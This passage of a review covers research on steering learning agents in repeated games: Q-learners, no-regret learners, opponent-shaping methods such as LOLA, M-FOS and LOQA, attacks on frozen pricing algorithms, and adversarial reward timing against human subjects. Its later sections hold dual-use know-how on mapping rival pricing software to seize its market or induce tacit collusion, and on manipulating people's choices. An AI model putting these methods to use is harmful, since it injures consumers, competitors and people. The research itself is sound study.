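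Another of Compte's experiments comes closer to steering. Two stateless Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2.5, 2, 1 and −0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1. Compte let a player add a small fixed bonus to its value for cooperating whenever it chose an action. When neither player used a bonus, the players averaged 1.16. When only one used a bonus of 0.04, about 4% of a typical value, its average rose to 1.45 and its opponent's to 1.56. The bonus was therefore profitable against a naive learner, although the learner gained more.

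*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) varies the starting point of learners facing a trained steering player, but the learners are language models rather than Q-learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the steering player had to offer cooperation for longer before it could exploit opponents that initially defected. The starting point made no difference in matching pennies.

### Two learners: optimistic starts

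Far more evidence comes from Q-learners playing each other. It shows how a learner's settings affect what it can be led to do, but it doesn't measure steering, because neither player chooses its moves to influence the other.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that starting values alone can take learners from defection to cooperation. Their learner remembers both players' last moves and plays against a copy of itself, with both copies sharing one table of values. At the start it prefers to defect in every state. Without exploration, it then passes through three phases:

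1. Both copies defect, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true level. If the starting value of cooperating in that state is higher than this level, they eventually switch to cooperating there.
2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because they still prefer to defect after cooperating. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls until cooperating looks better in that state too.
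3. They cooperate in every round. Their strategy is now win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov.

The starting values have to lie within certain limits. The experiments use a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Banchio and Mantegazza also studied. Each player has $2 and may put it into a shared pool, which is multiplied by g and split equally. With g = 1.8, mutual cooperation pays each player 3.6, mutual defection 2, defecting against a cooperator 3.8 and cooperating against a defector 1.8. With a discount factor of 0.6, the proof requires a starting value between 5 and 6.5 for cooperating after mutual defection, and between 6.5 and 9 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. When Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of their conditions, the learners didn't reach Pavlov.

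They also proved that the result holds with high probability when the learner explores, if the exploration and learning rates are both small enough. To test this, they ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of the two rates. Cooperation was most likely when both were low, and it never emerged at an exploration rate of 0.2. They define the exploration rate as the probability that the learner plays a move it doesn't prefer, so 0.2 corresponds to ε = 0.4 as defined here. A learner that stored its values in a neural network followed a similar path from defection to Pavlov.

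The result also depends on the payoffs. Pavlov can be stable only if the discount factor exceeds the gain from defecting against a cooperator divided by the loss when both players switch from cooperating to defecting. This ratio is 0.125 in the shared-pool game. In Littman and Stone's prisoner's dilemma it is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which no discount factor can exceed, so the proof doesn't apply there.

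The proof is at most suggestive for steering. It assumes that two copies of the learner share a table, so both always have the same highest-valued action and don't have to coordinate a return to cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues call this assumption the major limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which learners with separate tables still mostly played Pavlov but kept moving between strategies.

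Starting values can also lead to other outcomes. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proved that Q-learners will probably keep playing the strategies of a strict equilibrium of the repeated game forever if they start close enough to its values and their learning rate is small and shrinking. Such equilibria exist for almost any division of payoffs that gives each player more than it can secure alone, if players care enough about the future and can remember enough rounds.

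### Two learners: exploration and traps

Two stateless learners can keep returning to cooperation for a different reason: their estimates move together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

Their theory predicts when this can last. For two learners with the same starting values, in the limit of very small and frequent updates, the critical exploration rate in the shared-pool game is

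1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The critical rate is 0.18 for g = 1.2, 0.42 for g = 1.5 and 0.67 for g = 1.8. Above it, the learners end up defecting whatever their starting values. Below it, the result depends on the starting values: from some, the learners settle into defection, and from others, into a pattern in which they cooperate at least half the time. The simulations, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, gave all learners optimistic starting values, so they show what happens after a favourable start.

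Coupling also requires the value of the less-played action to go out of date. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that algorithms that update every action's value at the same speed avoid these cycles and learn not to play dominated actions, such as cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Updating this way would also prevent the alternating plan, which relies on a frozen value.

Compte asked whether two stateless learners that start with a slight preference for defecting can escape from mutual defection. The table gives the share of simulations in which they did so within 10,000 rounds. The payoffs were again 2.5, 2, 1 and −0.5.

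| Learning rate | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 20% | 47% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

To escape mutual defection, both learners have to try cooperating at the same time, and learn fast enough that a few such coincidences change their preferences. But the settings that made escape easy also made cooperation short-lived. With the best combination Compte tested (a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.075), the players cooperated only about 18% of the time.

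Banchio and Mantegazza's theory rules out such escapes. Compte attributes the difference to their continuous-time limit, in which two learners never experiment at the same time. A steering player could make escape easier than it is for two learners, because only one player would be exploring by chance, but nobody seems to have measured how much easier.

Compte's results seem to conflict with those of Bertrand and colleagues, who found that low exploration rates favour cooperation, because the learners differ in their starting values and memory. An optimistic learner with memory is already moving towards cooperation, so random moves can only divert it. A pessimistic learner without memory needs random moves to escape defection.

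With enough exploration, the starting point may stop mattering. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) reports that Q-learning in a network game approached a quantal response equilibrium from every starting condition once exploration was high enough. In such an equilibrium, each player favours better actions but still plays worse ones with some probability, so nobody fully best responds.

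### Two learners: a large grid of settings

The broadest search, in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023), covers learners that remember both players' last moves. It combines ten learning rates and ten exploration rates, each from 0.01 to 0.1, with many payoffs and discount factors. Schaefer simulated 100 games of a million rounds for each of the 150,000 combinations.

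Schaefer counted a pair's strategies as cooperative only if they led back from mutual defection and never left one player exploited more than half the time. To predict where such strategies appear, Schaefer used a simplified evolutionary model that measures how strongly a game's payoffs pull players towards cooperation and towards defection. Cooperative strategies began to emerge when the ratio of the two pulls reached

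δ/(1 − δ) × K(α) × ε,

where δ is the discount factor and K(α) is a correction that Schaefer estimated from the simulations for each learning rate. At a given learning rate, doubling the exploration rate therefore doubles the advantage that cooperation needs.

The main runs used optimistic starting values, equal to the worth of permanent mutual cooperation. With pessimistic values, equal to the payoff from mutual defection, the learners cooperated less often, but the boundary stayed in about the same place. For these learners, the payoffs and the exploration rate determined whether cooperation was possible, and the starting values affected how often it happened. This pattern is empirical and unproven, and it covers only pairs with identical settings.

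### When exploration stops

Many learners explore less over time, or stop exploring altogether. *Beyond Human Intervention* studies two Q-learners that explore at a rate of exp(−βt), where t is the number of training steps and β sets how fast exploration fades. It varies both β and the learning rate, and concludes that much of the outcome depends on exploration.

In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) analysed what happens after exploration ends. In their model, firms remember the last round's prices and set new ones by softmax until a fixed deadline, after which they always choose the price they value most. The firms charge the same price forever if two conditions hold at the deadline. First, every firm must value that price most, both in the current state and in the state where all firms have just charged it. Second, in the latter state, no firm may value any other price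 at more than charging the common price forever is worth.

These conditions concern only what the firms have learned. Undercutting may be profitable, but a firm that hasn't discovered this by the deadline never will. Chica and colleagues proved that firms starting with all values at zero have a positive probability of locking in a price above the competitive level. Their proof uses a possible history in which every firm happens to charge that price throughout the exploration period. The same argument works for the competitive price, so which of the two prices the firms lock in can depend on chance experiments.

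According to Chica and colleagues, Dolgopolov (2024) found that, as exploration fades, stateless Q-learners using softmax can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if they learn fast enough.

A steering player wouldn't have to leave such a lock-in to chance, although this too is an inference from self-play. If it wants the learner to yield in chicken, it must start defecting early enough for the learner to discover, before exploration ends, that yielding is the better response. If it wants to exploit the learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it benefits from waiting until exploration has ended. After that, no random defection can raise the learner's estimate of defecting again, and a steering player that has brought the learner back to cooperating can alternate between cooperating and defecting for as long as the game lasts.

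## Steering a learner whose rule or payoffs are unknown

A steering player often lacks some or all of the information it needs to plan over a learner's action values. For example, a shop competing with a rival's pricing software sees the rival's prices but not its costs or code. The steering player can try to infer the missing facts from the learner's moves, assume the learner follows a familiar kind of rule, or practise against many learners until it finds a strategy that works.

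### Inferring the learner's payoffs

In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) studied a steering player that knows its own payoffs but not the learner's. All it knows about the learner's rule is that the rule is no-regret, meaning that in the long run the learner does as well per round as its best single action in hindsight. Earlier work had shown that a steering player who knows such a learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value in almost any game. Zhang and colleagues proved that no strategy achieves this against every no-regret learner when the learner's payoffs are unknown, even if the steering player has narrowed them down to two possibilities.

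Their proof uses two small games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. The figure 0.1 stands for any positive number below one half.

| Steering player, learner | Steering player's payoff | Learner's payoff in game 1 | Learner's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up, right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Down, left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1 the learner always does better with right, so the steering player should play down and accept a payoff of 0.1. In game 2 the learner prefers left when up is more likely than down. The steering player can get it to play left by playing up just over half the time, for an average payoff of nearly 0.5.

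Suppose the learner plays right in every round. A steering player that does well in game 1 must then play down in almost every round. In game 2 it would see the same moves, so it would play the same way and earn 0.1 instead of 0.5. The learner has no regret in either game, because right is its best response to down.

Brief experiments with up don't help. The learner in the proof switches to a standard no-regret method if its partner deviates from down too often, which protects it against other partners. But Zhang and colleagues design a different learner to defeat each steering strategy, and they set its tolerance above the amount of experimenting that the strategy can do in game 1 and still succeed. A naive Q-learner doesn't conceal its payoffs in this way. With a constant learning rate it isn't a no-regret learner either, so the theorem doesn't rule out steering it.

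Zhang and colleagues also showed that the steering player only needs to learn the range of its own mixed actions against which each learner action is a best response. It doesn't need the learner's exact payoffs, because doubling them all, or adding a bonus that depends only on the steering player's action, leaves these ranges unchanged. Once it has good estimates of the ranges, the steering player commits to a mixed action slightly inside the most profitable one, because the learner would be indifferent at the edge.

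They describe two kinds of learner that give this information away:

- An ascent learner shifts its probabilities towards whatever would have paid more against its partner's last mixed action. If both players have two actions, the direction of the shift shows on which side of the boundary the steering player's mixed action lies. Each test halves the remaining interval, so ten tests locate the boundary to within 0.001.
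- A mirror-ascent learner changes its probabilities by an amount that depends on the payoffs, with some random noise. A steering player that knows the formula and step sizes can work backwards from each change to the differences between the learner's payoffs. It plays each of its own actions many times to average out the noise.

A steering player who learns and then commits approaches the Stackelberg value slowly. If the learner's total regret over T rounds grows like √T, the steering player's total shortfall from that value grows like T^(3/4). The shortfall per round then shrinks like T^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues show that this dependence on the learner's regret is essentially the best possible.

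Both methods require the steering player to see the learner's probabilities, but with a Q-learner it can see only the moves. A cruder test should often be enough for a stateless Q-learner, although this is an inference from the update rule. The steering player can repeat each of its actions until the learner settles on a response, then record that response. Bully requires no other information about the learner, but the recorded response will be wrong if the learner explores too little to find its best one.

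### How many rounds this takes

Inference can take far longer against a mean-based learner, which responds to the average of all its partner's past play. After 1,000 rounds of one action, the steering player needs another 1,000 rounds of a different action before that action makes up half of its past play. Each widely different test can therefore double the length of the game, and twenty such tests could extend it from 1,000 rounds to about a billion.

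Brown and colleagues proved that approximating the Stackelberg value against such learners can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions. Later papers disagree on whether these are the learner's actions (*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*) or the steering player's (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*).

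The first of these papers avoids the exponential growth by seeking only a local optimum. Its algorithm changes the steering player's average behaviour only slightly between tests, and stops when no small change would improve the payoff much. The number of rounds then grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but it still grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The paper proves that this exponential growth is unavoidable. The payoff at a local optimum can be well below the Stackelberg value, although the two are equal in security games, where a defender decides which targets to guard.

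Handina and colleagues instead give the steering player advice, such as a simulator that predicts the learner's next move. With accurate enough advice, the player can steer several classes of no-regret learner in a polynomial number of rounds, provided that no learner action is a best response to only a tiny share of the steering player's mixed actions.

An error in predicting the learner's payoffs can be measured by how much it lowers the steering player's own payoff. Suppose a steering player in chicken believes that the learner gets 1.5 for cooperating against a defector. If the true figure is 1.2, always defecting is still the best commitment, so the steering player loses nothing. If it is 0.9, the learner will defect whatever the steering player does, and the steering player earns 1 by always defecting when it could have earned 1.5 by cooperating. Handina and colleagues proved that a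 player generally can't guarantee both a payoff near the Stackelberg value when a prediction of the learner's payoffs is accurate and no regret when it is wrong.

A Q-learner with a constant learning rate forgets old payoffs much faster than a mean-based learner. At a rate of 0.1, once it has tried an action 44 more times, all the earlier payoffs account for less than 1% of that action's value. The steering player can therefore test one behaviour after another without making each test longer than the last. The delay comes from actions the learner seldom tries, because their values stay out of date.

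### Assuming a type of learner

A steering player can skip much of this work if it guesses the learner's rule correctly and has only a few numbers to estimate. Chang and Kaelbling took this approach in *Playing is believing* (2001) against a learner that uses policy hill climbing (PHC). A PHC learner updates action values as a Q-learner does, but it also keeps a probability for each action. After each round, it shifts a small, fixed amount of probability towards the action with the highest value.

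Their program, PHC-Exploiter, estimates the size of these steps from the learner's moves. It compares how often the learner played each action in the last 5,000 rounds with how often in the 5,000 before that, and divides the difference by 5,000. It then uses the estimate to alternate between luring the learner into a habit and exploiting it.

In matching pennies, where PHC-Exploiter wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match, the cycle has four phases of equal length.

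| PHC-Exploiter | Learner's probability of heads | PHC-Exploiter's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays tails | Falls from 1 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Raises its probability of heads from 0 to 1/2 | Falls from 1/2 to 0 | −1/6 |
| Always plays heads | Rises from 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lowers its probability of heads from 1 to 1/2 | Rises from 1/2 to 1 | −1/6 |

In the second phase, PHC-Exploiter loses a little by still playing mostly tails, but this keeps the learner moving towards tails. Once the learner always plays tails, PHC-Exploiter switches to heads at once, while the learner can only change in small steps. The cycle averages 1/6 (about 0.17) per round if PHC-Exploiter knows the learner's probabilities and step size exactly. In a run of 100,000 rounds, using estimates of these, PHC-Exploiter averaged 0.08 against a variant of PHC that adjusts its step size depending on whether it is winning.

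PHC-Exploiter needs its own equilibrium strategy, which it gets from the payoff table or from a preliminary period of ordinary learning. In a game with a single pure-strategy equilibrium, it behaves like an ordinary PHC learner and ends at that equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, it therefore earns only the payoff from mutual defection, while a planner or Godfather could earn much more.

### When the model is wrong

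Overestimating an opponent can do as much harm as underestimating it. In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues built players that reason to different depths. A level-0 player ignores its opponent's reasoning. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is level-0 and predicts the opponent's moves from their past frequencies. A level-2 player assumes it faces a level-1 player, and so on.

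In a game much like matching pennies, a level-3 player exploited a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a level-1 opponent, because it was still predicting the moves of a level-2 player. Gallego and colleagues then gave the player a model of each opponent and had it count how often each model predicted the opponent's actual move. The player soon assigned most of the probability to the correct model.

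A player can do well even with a wrong model of its opponent. In the same experiments, a player chose between two boxes, one worth 50 and the other −50. An adversary put the prize in whichever box the player had recently chosen less often. A naive Q-learner averaged about −20, whereas random choice would have averaged 0. The adversary exploited the learner using only a running average of its choices, without knowing its action values or learning rate. A level-2 player averaged about 40 against the same adversary, even though it wrongly modelled the adversary as a learner.

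### LOQA: treating the opponent as a Q-learner

*LOQA: Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the opponent chooses its actions by softmax over its action values. A LOQA agent estimates what each action would earn the opponent against the agent's current strategy, and converts these estimates into probabilities. It can then calculate how a change in its own strategy would change those probabilities, without having to model the opponent's learning steps.

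Training adjusts the agent's strategy both to make its successful actions more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and to change the opponent's payoffs so that actions that benefit the agent become more attractive to the opponent. For example, if the agent defects more often after the opponent defects, the opponent's value for defecting falls. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained against each other arrived at a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

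Aghajohari and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Each coin belongs to one player, who loses points if the other takes it. LOQA agents averaged 0.3 against each other, close to the 0.35 that two players score if they always cooperate, and lost only 0.05 against a player that always defects. They trained in about two hours, compared with eight for POLA, an earlier method.

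LOQA can't shape opponents that don't act on their action values. Its model also differs from a real Q-learner because it calculates what an action would earn now, while a Q-learner's frozen values may be out of date. It therefore describes where a Q-learner's preferences would settle, but leaves out the delays that make the alternating plan possible.

In a later version of their paper, Gallego and colleagues tested LOQA in chicken, including against tabular Q-learners, which store their values in a table. Mutual cooperation gave each player 0 and mutual defection gave each −4. If only one player defected, it got 1 and the other got −2. The LOQA agent observed both players' payoffs and used them to estimate the learner's action values. It committed to defection, and the naive Q-learner eventually yielded, as it would have against Bully. A level-1 player also yielded.

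A level-2 player expected LOQA to yield, but LOQA never did, so both defected and received −4. The player that kept several opponent models recognised a committed defector and yielded, which limited its loss to 2. In the same game, the adaptive PHC variant yielded to a level-2 player, while a level-1 player yielded to the variant. Gallego and colleagues conclude that no fixed depth of reasoning is best, and that a player should choose its model based on what it observes.

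### Learning to steer by trial

LOLA ("Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness"), the early opponent-shaping method that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks one learning step ahead. It assumes that the opponent is a gradient learner, whose strategy θ₂ changes by a small step Δθ₂. The step depends on the LOLA agent's strategy θ₁. An ordinary learner would try to raise its current payoff V(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead tries to raise

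V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

the payoff it will receive after the opponent has learned. To calculate how θ₁ affects the opponent's step, it needs to know or estimate the opponent's strategy, payoffs and learning rule.

Lu and colleagues removed the need to calculate the opponent's learning step. Their method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), treats the whole learning process as an outer game:

- Each round of the outer game is a complete episode of the repeated game, after which the learner updates its strategy once.
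- The state is the pair of strategies that the two players have just used.
- M-FOS's move is the strategy it will use in the next episode.
- Its payoff is what it earns in that episode.

One play of the outer game covers a learning run of 100 updates. M-FOS plays this game repeatedly against newly created learners and gradually improves how it chooses strategies. Because it is trained to maximise its total payoff over the run, it can take an early loss to influence the learner's later behaviour.

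Lu and colleagues compared M-FOS with LOLA and with a second naive gradient learner. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. In chicken, each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −100 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets −1. The table gives average payoffs, with the naive learner's second.

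| Player facing the naive learner | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | −0.51, −2.14 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| LOLA | −1.30, −1.52 | 0.02, −0.02 | 0.94, −0.97 |
| Another naive learner | −1.98, −1.98 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough. It then switches between defecting and a strategy resembling zero-determinant extortion. The learner never adapts to these switches in time, so it earns less than the −2 it could guarantee by always defecting. In matching pennies, LOLA moves towards the equilibrium, where neither player wins, while M-FOS keeps leading the learner into predictable play.

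In chicken, M-FOS has only a tiny advantage over LOLA against a naive learner, because heading straight for the other player already works. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, since neither gave way. When M-FOS had to start with a random strategy, it lost to LOLA, −0.94 to 0.87, because LOLA committed to defection after a single update. When M-FOS could also choose its starting strategy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. Two M-FOS agents averaged about zero after training that began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

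### Longer memories and better learning signals

M-FOS uses one neural network to choose a strategy for each episode and, in larger games, another to play it. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) replaced both with a single network, called Shaper, that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Shaper uses events within an episode to time its rewards and punishments, and changes between episodes to track how the opponent is learning.

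Khan and colleagues tested Shaper against learners trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Lu and colleagues', Shaper averaged −0.1 and the learner −2.8, so in most rounds Shaper must have defected while the learner cooperated. With M-FOS, the averages were −0.6 and −2.3. In matching pennies, Shaper won 0.9 per round and M-FOS 0.8, while Good Shepherd, a similar method without memory across episodes, won nothing. The learner in this game can find a best response to any fixed strategy, so the steering player has to keep changing its own.

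In another test, the learner stopped updating after two episodes, which never happened during Shaper's training. Shaper switched to the best response to the learner's frozen strategy, but Good Shepherd did not adjust.

Shaping can also benefit the learner. Khan and colleagues built a larger prisoner's dilemma in which players explore a grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each, while Shaper earned 22.44 and its learner 21.49. Early on, Shaper collected most of the defect coins, which left the learner with cooperate coins and let it discover that cooperation was rewarded. M-FOS earned only 15.49, but its learner earned 23.88.

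The same study found that the Coin Game is a poor test of memory, because the positions of players and coins often reveal who defected. Good Shepherd can't remember who defected, but it scored 5.44, compared with 4.63 for Shaper.

Meulemans and colleagues addressed a different weakness, in how the steering agent learns from its results. Policy-gradient learners usually play a batch of games in parallel and update their strategy from all of them together. In a batch of 100 games, a single move by the steering agent affects only the rest of its own game before the update. After the update, it affects all 100, because the learner uses its new strategy in every game.

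Meulemans and colleagues' method, learning-aware policy gradients, weights each move's effects on the current game and on later games in the right proportion. They found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game, which can mask the benefit of changing the learner. Shaper avoids this problem with an evolutionary search, which tries random variations of the whole network. Learning-aware policy gradients instead calculate how to improve the network from observed play, without requiring the opponent's strategy or learning rule.

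### What carries over to Q-learners

Nearly all the learners that LOLA, M-FOS, Shaper and learning-aware policy gradients were used against were gradient learners. LOLA's calculation relies on the learner's strategy changing smoothly, so it doesn't apply directly to an ε-greedy Q-learner, whose usual action can switch abruptly.

M-FOS's outer game still applies in principle, since it only requires the learner to follow a fixed rule. If the state is the learner's action values instead of its strategy, the decision problem is much the same as the one Arslantas and colleagues solved on a grid. M-FOS would search for a plan by trial and error instead of computing one from a known rule. A version with memory, such as Shaper, might not need access to the action values, because past moves and payoffs contain much of the same information.

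The payoffs are less likely to carry over. Shaper's opponent averaged −2.8, below the −2 of mutual defection. But in the alternating example, no plan could keep the stateless Q-learner's payoff below that of mutual defection for long. The most direct evidence on tabular Q-learners is Gallego and colleagues' test in chicken, where LOQA achieved the same outcome as always defecting.

Learning by trial also takes a lot of practice. Lu and colleagues ran 4,096 games in parallel, each with a learner that M-FOS could reset and face again. Gallego and colleagues point out that a player facing an unknown opponent usually gets only one match. Such a player would have to practise on simulated learners first, and to build those it would still have to guess what kind of learner it will meet.

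Since 2025, Zhang et al. and Handina et al. have studied what a steering player must know about an unfamiliar learner and how much it loses by acting on wrong information. According to Gallego et al., the "advantage alignment" of Duque et al. (2025) unifies LOLA and its successors in a single framework. Other researchers have begun to train language models to shape one another's learning.

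## Tests on pricing algorithms, people and language models

Researchers have also tried to steer pricing software, human volunteers and language models. The attacker did not know the target's decision rule in advance in any of these tests. The tests differ in whether the target was still learning and how much of the target's experience the attacker controlled, and both affect how far the results apply to a Q-learner in a repeated game.

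### Mapping a frozen pricing algorithm

In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (2023), Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye attacked three Q-learning programs published as models of pricing software, one by Tesauro and Kephart, one by Klein, and one by Calvano and colleagues. In the tests, two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to produce. Each firm repeatedly sees both firms' current prices and then picks its next price from 25 options between 0 and 1.

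Each pricer first trained against a copy of itself for between 20,000 and 10 million rounds. Rocher and colleagues then froze the pricer's action values and replaced the copy with an attacker. The frozen pricer always responded to a given pair of prices with the same next price, so the attacker could predict it completely after seeing its response to each of the 625 pairs once.

The attack has three steps:

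1. The attacker explores by trying new prices at random. When it has tried them all from the current pair, it takes the shortest known route to the nearest pair where some remain.
2. It searches its map for the repeating cycle of prices that gives it the highest average profit. A standard graph algorithm does this exactly.
3. It leads the market to that cycle and stays on it.

Exploration took at most 1,753 rounds. If both firms changed their prices every five minutes, that would be about six days.

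The table gives average profits, with the pricer's first and its opponent's second. The last column shows a strategy in which the attacker shares the gains.

| Pricer | Buyers | Two copies of the pricer | Attacker maximises its own profit | Attacker shares the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | All choose the cheaper firm | 0.002, 0.003 | 0.000, 0.600 | 0.300, 0.300 |
| Klein | All choose the cheaper firm, but fewer buy at higher prices | 0.091, 0.091 | 0.000, 0.243 | 0.091, 0.091 |
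| Calvano and colleagues | Some stay with the dearer firm | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255, 0.255 |

The attacker took the whole market from the first two pricers by leading them to charge high prices and undercutting them. In Klein's market, a monopolist charging p earns p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so the attacker's profit of 0.243 was close to the most a monopolist could earn. Calvano's pricer kept some of its buyers because they cared about more than price.

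This attack exploits a frozen policy. The pricer's value estimates never change, so the attacker cannot manipulate them and only has to find out which price follows which. A planner like the one Arslantas and colleagues built must also predict how each round will change the learner's next choice.

Much simpler pricing rules have the same weakness. In 2011, two sellers' software drove the price of a book about flies on Amazon to more than $23 million. One program always charged 1.270589 times the other seller's price. Rocher and colleagues suggest that a rival could lead such a program up to the highest price buyers will pay and hold it there. For example, a rival charging $78.70 would make the program charge $100, and would also be the cheaper seller.

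### Sharing the gains so that the victim does not react

A firm whose profits collapse is likely to revise its software or turn it off. Rocher and colleagues therefore designed a second strategy, adversarial collusion, which raises both firms' profits above the competitive level. The attacker looks for the cycle that gives the two firms the highest average profit while keeping their profits equal. It can't see its rival's profit, so it assumes that both firms have the same costs and face the same demand. The rival's profit at any pair of prices is then what the attacker earned when the prices were swapped.

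Compared with the first strategy, sharing reduces the attacker's profit by 50% against Tesauro and Kephart's pricer, 63% against Klein's and 30% against Calvano's. Sharing benefits the attacker only if the victim would otherwise respond.

The shared profits are also no higher than what two copies of the same pricer earned against each other, except with Tesauro and Kephart's pricer. Two of Klein's pricers earned exactly the same 0.091 each, and two of Calvano's earned almost the same total. The strategy's advantage in those markets is that one firm can bring about the collusive outcome alone, without its rival using the same software. Rocher and colleagues note that competition law in the European Union and the United States might not cover this, because the firms have made no agreement.

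A third variant takes as much as possible while keeping the victim's profit within 0.04 of its level before the attack. Against Calvano's pricer, the attacker still earned 0.360, almost as much as with no such limit, and the pricer earned 0.242. The victim would see little change in its own profit, though it could notice that its rival was earning far more.

### When the victim retrains

Rocher and colleagues also let the victim retrain fully against the attacker's new strategy. The attacker then mapped the retrained pricer and attacked it again. The researchers repeated this over ten stages.

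With Klein's pricer, the firm earning more switched after each attack or retraining. The attacker earned 0.24 and the pricer nothing after the first attack. Retraining raised the pricer's profit to 0.25 and cut the attacker's to zero, then the next attack brought the attacker's profit back to 0.25. Profits tended to fall in later stages. When Calvano's pricer first retrained, its profit rose from 0.23 to 0.36, slightly more than the attacker's 0.32. With Tesauro and Kephart's pricer, the attacker's profit fell from 0.60 to 0.05 and recovered to 0.38, after which both firms earned almost nothing.

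Once the attacker settles on a cycle, its strategy no longer changes, so the retrained pricer can learn a best response to it, as Watkins and Dayan's guarantee would suggest. Each side profits while the other's strategy is fixed.

The attack also works with three firms. A single attacker facing two frozen pricers earned 0.280, 0.238 and 0.277 in the three markets, while no victim earned more than 0.167. But the map has 15,625 price combinations with three firms, and each additional firm multiplies that number by 25.

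*Beyond Human Intervention* found further signs that Q-learning pricers cope badly with unfamiliar behaviour once they have converged. When the experimenters held the price of one of two such pricers just above the competitive level, the other cut its price too little and lost most of its market share.

The same study presents an attacker that can follow a changing target. This attacker is a Q-learner with a neural network that takes account of the last ten rounds. It learns from both old and recent observations, and relies more on the recent ones when its profits fall. It learned to exploit a frozen pricer or to share profits with it, although it needed more rounds than Rocher and colleagues' attacker. When the experimenters made the target suddenly lower its price, the attacker followed at once and later settled into a new pattern. The target did not learn that change from the attacker's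 moves.

### Pricers that are still learning

Rocher and colleagues suggest that an attacker could start earlier, while the pricer is still learning, and adjust its own prices so that the pricer learns to charge high ones, but they didn't test this. No published experiment appears to have tested a Q-learning pricer that keeps updating its values against an attacker that plans its prices.

*Beyond Human Intervention* studied two Q-learners that set prices and reduced their exploration at different speeds. The one that explored for longer tended to earn more in the end, because it was still learning after its rival had settled and could adapt to the rival's fixed behaviour. Neither learner chose prices to influence the other, but a firm could gain this advantage on purpose by setting its learner to explore for longer.

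*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) analyses that choice as a game in which firms pick how fast their algorithms learn. The result depends on when undercutting is most profitable:

- **Strategic substitutes:** a firm gains more by undercutting a rival with a high price than one with a low price. If one firm's algorithm learns faster, its rival's algorithm converges more slowly, and the firm can exploit it for longer.
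- **Strategic complements:** a firm gains more by undercutting a rival with a low price. Faster learning by one firm now speeds up its rival too, which offsets part of the benefit.

Littman and Stone's prisoner's dilemma belongs to the first group if cooperating represents setting a high price. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator but by only 1 against a defector. A player may therefore only need to adapt faster to prolong the period in which its opponent loses payoff while learning.

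If Q-learners can be exploited in this way, firms may not want to use them. Den Boer and colleagues argued in 2022 that rational firms would abandon Q-learning for a strategy that exploits their rivals' algorithms during training. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) recounts this argument but leaves open whether firms would do this, and studies firms that have already committed to learning algorithms.

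### Steering people by timing rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested attacks on subjects that kept learning throughout. In their main task, a participant chooses between two squares 100 times and sees a smiling face if the choice earns a reward. Before each choice, an adversary decides whether choosing each square would earn a reward. Its goal is to make the participant prefer one target square, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. If the timing of rewards made no difference, people would choose the target about half the time.

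Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using records of the task played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary by trial and error against this network instead of real participants. During the experiment, the network received each participant's choices and rewards, and the adversary used the network's internal state to decide what to do next.

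| Target | Share of choices that went to the target square |
|---|---|
| Simulated Q-learners | 73.4% |
| 157 people | 70% |

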